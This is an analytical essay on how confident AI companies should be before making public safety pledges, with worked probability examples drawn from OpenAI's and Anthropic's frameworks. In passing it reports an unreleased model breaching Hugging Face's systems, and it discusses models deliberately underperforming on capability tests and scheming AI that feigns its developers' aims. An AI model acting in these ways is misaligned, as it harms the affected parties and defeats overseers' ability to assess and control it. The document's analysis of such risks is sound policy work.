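# How Confident AI Companies Should Be Before They Make Public Safety Commitments

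## What companies pledge and what it means to be confident in a pledge

A safety commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by an AI company that it will take or avoid some action for the sake of safety. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, have published many pledges since 2023. These cover tests before release, protections against misuse and theft, resources for research, and the conditions under which a company would stop building a system. Most began as voluntary promises when few binding laws covered the same issues, so governments, employees and the public have had to judge for themselves how much to rely on these promises.

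Companies have missed some of these pledges and rewritten others, which raises the question of how confident a company should be before it makes one. A company's confidence level is the probability it assigns, when making a pledge, to keeping it. The appropriate level depends partly on what the company is promising.

### The kinds of pledge

A threshold pledge ties a company's conduct to what its systems can do. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI pledged not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model at the more severe "Critical" level, it required safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could break into many well-defended systems without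 human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown around that decision: a two-week pause in some training, a larger training run on hold, and tighter isolation of research machines. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The case is not a clean test of the pledge, because OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to another unreleased OpenAI model's recent breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

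A date pledge sets a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen organisations each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy for managing severe risks, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

A resource pledge names an amount. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team to work out how humans could control AI much smarter than themselves, and dedicated to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this allocation.)

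A procedure pledge commits a company to a routine. In the July 2026 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers Anthropic's models pose and the protections in place.

These pledges break for different reasons. A company has almost complete control over whether it publishes a report on time, but less over whether it finishes a piece of research by a given month. Handing over a fifth of its compute is physically easy but hurts its business, and managers must keep choosing to do it for years. A company can nearly always keep a threshold pledge by holding the model back until the protections are ready. Being confident in such a pledge therefore mostly means being confident that the company will accept the wait when rivals are releasing products and investors are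 asking questions.

### Plans, forecasts and goals

OpenAI's Superalignment announcement contains a forecast, a plan and a goal as well as the compute pledge. The forecast is that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it can turn out wrong without OpenAI having broken a promise. The plan is to share the results broadly, which OpenAI intended at the time but might reconsider. The goal is to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI called this goal incredibly ambitious and said it was not guaranteed to reach it, so the announcement did not promise a solution by 2027. OpenAI could have stated the goal honestly even if it privately saw only a 10% chance of success, but pledging the compute with only a 10% chance of delivering it in mind would have been deceptive.

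Anthropic draws the line more explicitly. In October 2024 it published a plan for the safeguards it intended to build for ASL-3, the next tier of protections in its policy, which Anthropic (2026) labels "non-binding descriptions". Since February 2026 it has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it tries to meet and reports on but does not promise to meet. On 5 May 2026 Anthropic moved the target for the first phase of a set of long-shot research projects from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted the resources for a different goal. Such a change is routine for a public goal, but if the target had been a date pledge, Anthropic would have been revising the pledge ten days before the deadline.

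These labels can overlap. Anthropic's policy requires the company to maintain the Roadmap and report on it, which is a procedure pledge, but the items in the Roadmap are not pledges. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company's "commitments" had become so loose that the contrast with "public goals" hardly meant anything, and wrote, "We need new words for things." He has a point about the vocabulary, though the dated targets are at least easy to check.

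Readers can also mistake recommendations to others for pledges. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is a proposal for shared standards, so OpenAI would not break a pledge if it failed to persuade anyone.

### The main sets of pledges

The first large set of pledges came from the White House in July 2023. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight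 commitments. They are mostly procedures, such as red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its flaws) and publishing reports on new models. Some are softly worded, with companies agreeing to "work toward" sharing information and "prioritize" research on societal risks. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further. Besides the deadline for a framework, the signatories agreed to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text. It also allows the signatories' approaches to "evolve in the future" provided they publish their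 reasons, so a company can change much of what it promised without breaking the agreement.

The safety frameworks are the third set and the most detailed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, when twenty organisations had signed at Seoul. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require new protections, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Companies keep revising these documents. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to do the same because its models were approaching or reaching levels that had been only hypothetical in its framework.

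### What a confidence level is

A company can estimate its chance of keeping a pledge only if it is clear what would count as keeping it, and many pledges leave that unclear. Anthropic once finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month interval had ended. It listed this as falling short of the letter of its policy, but a lenient scorer would have counted the pledge as kept. The compute pledge is similarly unclear because it does not specify how much the company had to provide in any one year, so an outsider could hardly have declared it broken before the four years were up. Worse, OpenAI itself decides when it has sufficiently minimised a risk. An Alignment Forum critic, in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, objected that OpenAI had never published the standard it applies, so outsiders would learn nothing even if it followed its process perfectly. A company can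 be 99% sure of keeping a pledge that it will interpret for itself, but that confidence is of little use to anyone else.

Suppose, then, a pledge with a sharp edge: a company will finish a piece of safety engineering by a stated month. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real company. The staff think it as likely as not that the work will take 12 months or less, so 12 months is the median. Their uncertainty has a lognormal shape, a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the duration, which suits projects because they can overrun by much more than they can finish early. The spread (the standard deviation of that logarithm) is 0.5. In plainer terms, there are about two chances in three that the work will take between 7 and 20 months. The month to announce is then

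12 × exp(0.5 × z)

where z depends on the confidence the company wants: 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%.

| Confidence of meeting the date | Month to announce (spread 0.5) | Month to announce (spread 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 18 | 28 |
| 90% | 23 | 43 |
| 95% | 27 | 62 |
| 99% | 38 | 123 |

A company that announces month 12, its internal best estimate, will miss the date half the time. Raising its confidence from 50% to 80% moves the date six months later, and going from 80% to 95% adds another nine. In the right-hand column, the median is the same but the staff are less sure of it, and the month for 90% confidence nearly doubles. Two companies with identical best estimates could therefore announce dates 20 months apart, both in good faith and both at 90%. A listener who hears only "month 23" cannot tell whether it is the company's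 best estimate or a pessimistic bound, a date set far enough past its best estimate that the company will meet it even if things go badly.

AI companies seldom say, even roughly, how confident they are in what they publish. In one exception, Anthropic stated "high confidence" in most of a Roadmap goal on checking whether models behave as intended, and "moderate confidence" in the parts that depend on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

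### Many pledges at once

Large AI companies all make more than one pledge. Suppose a company makes ten, each with a 90% chance of success, and the failures are independent. The chance of keeping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a newspaper looking for a broken promise will find at least one about two times in three. On average, the company breaks one. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten, it needs about 99% confidence in each. For the engineering task above, that moves the announcement from month 23 to about month 38.

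However, failures are unlikely to be independent. If a single cause determined the outcome of all ten pledges, the company would have a 90% chance of keeping them all and a 10% chance of breaking them all. A mixed case is more plausible. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, such as a rival's sudden leap, that breaks all ten pledges, and independent mishaps make up the rest of each pledge's 10% risk. The chance of keeping all ten is then about 55%. Pledges can also compete for the same engineers, so that keeping one makes missing another more likely, and the chance of keeping them all can then fall below 35%. Something similar happened in May 2026, when Anthropic postponed one goal to speed up another, although these were goals rather than pledges. In all these cases the company still breaks one pledge in ten on average. Correlation affects whether the failures come singly or together,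 and failures that come together are likely to happen under the kind of pressure the pledges were meant to withstand.

### Caution in two directions

Advising a company to "be cautious" when drafting a pledge is ambiguous. Someone pessimistic about danger will want a stricter pledge, with an earlier trigger and stronger protections, while someone who doubts the company can deliver will want a weaker one, with a later date and more conditions.

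OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the former kind of caution, a margin of safety against the danger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, about three weeks before it concluded that the model had. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, similarly set a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the point where danger might begin. But the buffer made the policy harder to keep, because Anthropic had to deliver that as well. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and in October 2024 it dropped the figure, saying that the science of testing was too immature to specify a precise buffer.

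In the engineering example, suppose protections must be ready when a model crosses a threshold, which it will do in month 18. There is about a 20% chance that the protections will be late and the company will have to hold the model back. If the company grows more worried about the danger and sets a stricter threshold that the model will reach in month 12, that chance rises to 50%. The stricter pledge is safer if the company is willing to wait, but a company that isn't willing becomes more likely to break its promise.

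Anthropic's current policy is openly pessimistic about what the company can deliver alone. It gives recommendations for how the whole industry should keep catastrophic risk low, but says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because a developer that paused alone might hand the lead to developers with weaker protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, on balance sided with the company, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. Mowshowitz saw almost no meaningful commitment left in the same policy about which models Anthropic would release. In much of the disagreement over pledges, one side asks how bad the danger might be, the other asks how much the company can really do, and each considers its own answer the careful one.

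The main answers to how confident a company should be are these:

- It should pledge what safety requires, even if it is unsure that it can manage it, because the danger ought to set the standard.
- It should publish targets that are ambitious but achievable, and accept some misses as the price of making itself do work it would otherwise put off.
- It should pledge only what it is nearly certain to deliver, so that other people can plan around its word.
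- It should publish the odds alongside the goal, so that nobody mistakes a hope for a guarantee.
- It should rely less on promises and more on law and outside reviewers, as Paul Scharre urged in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) when he called the White House pledges a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation.

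## Pledging what safety requires, even if the company may not manage it

An AI model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether or not its developer knows how to guard it. This is the main reason for deriving a pledge from the level of risk. If a company promises only the protections it expects to have ready, its promises will be weakest where protections are hardest to build. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) drew the contrast: a company can pick the strongest standards that still let it keep building, or it can pick standards that are clearly sufficient for safety. (RSPs, or responsible scaling policies, are an early name for safety frameworks.)

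A company that picks the sufficient standards may not have the protections when it needs them, but it can still keep its pledge by holding the model back. Its chance of keeping the pledge is

P(ready) + P(not ready) × P(waits if not ready)

In the engineering project from the previous section, the model is due to cross the threshold in month 12, and the protections have an even chance of being ready by then. A company that is 90% sure it would wait if they were late can be 95% confident in its pledge. If safety required something much harder, with a 5% chance of being ready in time, the same company could still be about 90% confident. A company with only a 20% chance of waiting could be 60% confident in the easier case and 24% in the harder one. So a company can honestly pledge protections it will probably not have in time, provided it is nearly certain to wait for them.

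METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which first set out the idea, applied this reasoning to AI that could cause human extinction. Guarding such an AI might take major advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a company could commit to pausing indefinitely until those advances came. METR also hoped that conditional pledges would appeal to people who disagree about how near the danger is. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects such a pledge to require little more than some testing.

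Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, argued that people who call for a pause presumably have in mind some condition for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition down. He thought companies would agree because they give up future value more readily than present value, and the strictest conditions apply only to models they have not yet built. He is probably right, but if so, a company's agreement is weak evidence that it will meet those conditions once they apply.

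### How an if-then pledge works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these ideas in 2023, worked through an example for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. In what he called an if-then commitment, a company pledges that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay if necessary. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that advice out of the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that can't manage both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development at the first signs that a model was approaching capability X.

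Anthropic had already turned this form of commitment into a procedure in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training such a model, and to put it through expert red-teaming before deploying it. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models sooner than it could meet the policy's safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect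 of the policy.

If a test for the next level came out positive during training, Anthropic would proceed as follows:

1. If the security measures for the next level already exist, activate them and continue training.
2. If they don't, pause training and study whether the test was too cautious.
3. If it was, and the model is not close to the next level, design better tests, amend the policy and resume.
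4. If the model is close to the next level, keep training paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
5. If the model has already passed the next level, lock down the weights at once and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. In the terms of the formula, this promise made waiting more likely but did not get the protections ready sooner.

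The October 2024 version began requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, or else to act as though it had. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training on any model of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place. Protections against misuse were required only for deployment, so training could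 resume without them.

Neither version of Anthropic's policy derived every requirement from risk. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. It had not yet defined the levels that might need research breakthroughs, and in 2023 it promised only to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. The commenter on Hubinger's essay thought such postponement suggested that companies would wait to see what they could achieve and then call it the standard. Hubinger preferred an explicit gap, because nobody yet knew what evidence would show that a model capable of taking over was safe. Openly leaving a requirement undefined is better than inventing one, but until the company defines it, nobody can say what would make the company stop.

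### Margins of safety

Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to come out positive somewhat below the level it worried about. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, with a test at every fourfold increase. Suppose a test first comes out positive at one unit, so that real danger begins at six. In the worst case, a model passes at 0.99 units and training continues until the next test, at just under four. That test comes out positive when effective compute can grow only about 1.5-fold more before the danger begins. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning.

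Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it would take about half a year (ln 6 / ln 35) to use up the sixfold margin, though a single large training run could use it up much faster. If the company in the engineering example started work only when the warning came, it would have about an 8% chance of finishing within six months. The margin would stop it from building a dangerous model by accident, but it would usually still have to wait for the work to be finished.

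Wider margins bring more false alarms, and each one means pausing work on a harmless model. METR acknowledged that perhaps no one would manage to build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly going off. In 2024 Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure, which it had not managed to measure, and relied on looser kinds of caution. It would informally forecast how much capability further training might add. If a model fell just below a threshold, the company could restrict further scaling to less than the usual fourfold step. It also set an early checkpoint for automated AI research, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

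### Escape clauses

METR's founding document already included an exception to the promise to stop scaling. If careful companies stopped while careless ones raced ahead, the world might end up in more danger, so METR suggested that a company could in some scenarios continue. It would first have to believe that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and to have exhausted every other way of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The exception weakens the promise, but a company using it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few executives would want to sign that statement, and signing it would give regulators a reason to intervene.

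Anthropic wrote a narrower exception in 2023. It said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

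In October 2024 a different footnote restored much of that excuse. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that the risk it added would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had an exception too, but it was meant for something like a rogue state, whereas the 2024 wording covered an ordinary commercial rival, even one that had not yet crossed the threshold. Every developer can also use this reasoning at once, so if three companies are all approaching a threshold, each can call its own contribution small next to the other two.

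OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a similar clause that April. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its trigger is tighter than Anthropic's because the rival must already have released a high-risk system. But OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and it only has to admit that it adjusted its requirements, whereas METR would have had it admit that its work was unsafe. The test of overall risk also gets easier to pass as rivals behave worse, because each further danger adds less to the total.

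Escape clauses make a pledge easier to keep without necessarily changing what the company does. Suppose there is a 40% chance that protections will be late, and that in three-quarters of those cases a rival will already have released a similar model without them. A company that would wait only if there were no such rival will keep an unconditional pledge to wait 70% of the time. If it adds a rival clause, it will keep the pledge 100% of the time while releasing the same models. Readers who overlook the clause will think they have been promised more. When Anthropic replaced its policy, Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could still easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that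 Anthropic was responsible for this.

### Whether anyone knows where danger begins

A company can't base a pledge on risk unless it knows where the risk begins. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks and argued that no company knows this. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long worried about human extinction from AI, though the views are their own. They pointed out that companies treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least. Better prompts or further training may reveal more capability, and a capable model may deliberately underperform.

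They also objected that companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard only against those. Anthropic, for instance, recognised that highly persuasive models might be risky but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues added that a defence covering 99% of the weak points can succeed only 1% of the time against an adversary looking for gaps. If they are right, a company could be 99% confident of keeping its pledge and still have little idea whether doing so would prevent a catastrophe.

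Anthropic's 2024 policy partly meets this standard. The company committed to testing models without their safety training, accounting for theft and later modification, and treating a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. Under that rule, more doubt should lead to more protection, but someone has to decide whether enough doubt remains. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it published a separate report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. OpenAI gave doubt more weight with Astra, tightening security before it had confirmed that the model was Critical.

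No such rule covers a danger for which nobody has set a threshold. Hubinger answered that dangerous capabilities probably rise together, so a test for one gives warning of the rest. If so, a company would know when to worry, but not which protections to build. The MIRI authors wanted companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its benefits. Their objection therefore supports a stricter pledge based on risk, which would be even harder for a company to satisfy.

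### Whether a company would really stop

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies will probably neither meet such a strict standard nor stop when they fail to meet it. He considered high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested limiting the total risk to about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies would make such a case below 20% if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts.

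One obstacle is security, because a company would have to protect the weights from the best-resourced hacking operations of the most capable states. Another is scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that favourable evidence would lower his estimate of the risk of scheming to around 3%. Even then, the company would need to cut the risk by a further factor of about 12. It might do so by restricting and monitoring the AI so that the AI could do little harm even if it were scheming. But he saw perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold cut this way at a cost it could bear.

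If the case can't be made, the company can keep its pledge only by waiting. Greenblatt expected the wait to last many years and to cost the company its place as a leading developer, so he thought no company was likely to accept it without outside pressure. He added that a relatively responsible company often *shouldn't* pause, because it could use its own AI to reduce the risk from others. With his upper figure of 20% for being ready, a company would have to be 87.5% sure of waiting to be 90% confident in its pledge. Greenblatt gave no figure for the chance of waiting, but if it were 10%, for example, the company's confidence would be 28%.

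No company has clearly promised to meet a standard this high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, complained that the framework's sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance. But the objection to such a high standard applies to any pledge strict enough to be called "what safety requires".

A defender can reply that a company partly controls how likely it is to wait. Greenblatt himself suggested that a company could bind itself more firmly by explaining its policy clearly and asking employees to hold it to that policy. Anthropic's promise to prepare its finances for a pause would also have helped, but Collman and colleagues noted that Anthropic later removed it and that no other company they reviewed had made a similar promise. The 2024 policy still provided for exercises to rehearse a training pause.

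Some evidence also suggests that companies will accept limited pauses. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it could not rule out that level for Astra, it paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a real sacrifice, but work that met the requirements could continue. The episode somewhat supports risk-based pledges when a partial pause is enough. It is only weak evidence about whether a company would accept a full stop lasting several years, the case Greenblatt had in mind.

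In 2023, a commenter on Hubinger's essay proposed that companies write two policies, a very strict one that they would adopt if others agreed to do the same and a weaker one that they would follow alone. The commenter added that a company whose two policies were identical had made a mistake. With separate policies, a company could state what safety requires without claiming that it would give up its business to meet those requirements. Anthropic's policy has roughly followed this structure since February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause alone.

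## Pledging targets that are ambitious but achievable

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a set of goals the company thought it could reach. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite. He thought a company would get more safety work done by aiming for difficult goals its staff believed they could reach than by promising whatever safety requires.

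### The February 2026 rewrite

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two nearly match. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and it also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

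Anthropic's own plan differs from its recommendations for AI developers at the threshold for automated research, which it would reach if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. It recommends that developers at this threshold be able to stop thieves backed by the most capable states, and prevent even their own chief executives from misusing a model. Its own plan is to explore unconventional security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

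Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safety levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It pointed out that RAND, a research organisation, had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Some pledges to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three situations, using "highly capable" to describe a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

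| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protections |
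| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither pledge to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worried Anthropic when it wrote the policy. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. So Anthropic has kept some of the disclosure that METR wanted from a company using an escape clause, but not the commitment to pause that such a clause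 would waive.

The regular Risk Reports are meant to make such decisions visible. In each one, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its protections, says whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports also cover internal-only models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to advance work that needs several departments and conflicts with commercial priorities. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

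Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months. In April, it clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it to, and later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, instead of for all regular-clearance staff.

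Two of the four revisions also changed the definition of the automated-research threshold. In April, Anthropic specified that AI had to double the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If AI systems would normally become nine times more capable in a year, measured by effective compute, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define precisely. Still, it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a definition that it keeps adjusting as it gets closer to the threshold.

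### Why a rigid pledge can do harm

Karnofsky thinks any rigid pledge will make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right pledge, and harder to do the right thing if it didn't. The less confident a company is that it can write a commitment that will still be good when circumstances change, the more it should worry about making one.

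A company therefore needs to estimate both the chance that it can keep a pledge and the chance that it will still want to. It might be 95% sure that it could build some protection by a given date but only 60% sure that the protection would still be the best use of its engineers' time. Karnofsky says Anthropic considered both when it wrote its Roadmap. It asked the people who would do the work whether they thought a goal was doable, and it asked under what circumstances the company might regret having set the goal.

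Karnofsky also judges a pledge by how much it reduces risk for each unit of "business pain". He cares about this pain because of its effect on staff, not because he values profit for its own sake. He expects staff who find a requirement unreasonable to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, or to turn against safety work altogether. He hopes to reduce risk in increments, and doesn't share the view that only a dramatic improvement in safety can prevent disaster. Someone who held that view would reject his trade-off.

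He wants a published target to be a forcing function, something that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. He thinks the best targets are ambitious, achievable and good to reach under many circumstances. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

The engineering project from the earlier sections shows why this might be so. Suppose extra effort would cut the median time from 12 months to 9, with the same spread of 0.5. If the deadline is month 3, the effort raises the chance of success only from 0.3% to 1.4%, so the staff have little reason to make it. If the deadline is month 24, they already have a 92% chance, and the effort raises it only to 98%. Effort matters most for a deadline around month 10, where it raises the chance from 36% to 58%. This simple model assumes that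 people care only about whether they meet the deadline. If it is roughly right, the most motivating target is one the company will often miss even when it tries hard, which makes it a poor basis for a promise that others will rely on.

### What happened under the old policy

Karnofsky's best example of a forcing function is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The ASL-3 standard required the company to make it hard to jailbreak its models for help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved exemptions, and get partner companies to apply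 the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, the company would not have reached the same level of protection.

He was in a good position to see this, but he also helped design the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is unsure whether the work was worth the effort. Anthropic also derived the target from the level of risk, not from what it thought it could achieve, which is awkward for his argument. The target turned out to be achievable under a policy that threatened to hold back Anthropic's models. The episode supports ambitious targets, but it can't show that they would have worked as well without that threat.

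Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on information security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, to make a model's weights harder to steal because the files are so large. He now doubts that protecting the weights deserved so much priority over many smaller, less glamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks.

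Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it included stopping technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the new limits on data. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still met the standard partly by narrowing it.

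Preparation for ASL-4 went worst. Most people at Anthropic understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the next levels. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time he expected to have, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect soon, and the urgency they had felt during the ASL-3 work disappeared.

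The unreachable target also put pressure on Anthropic's assessment of its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would require the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can make a company less likely to notice that the pledge applies.

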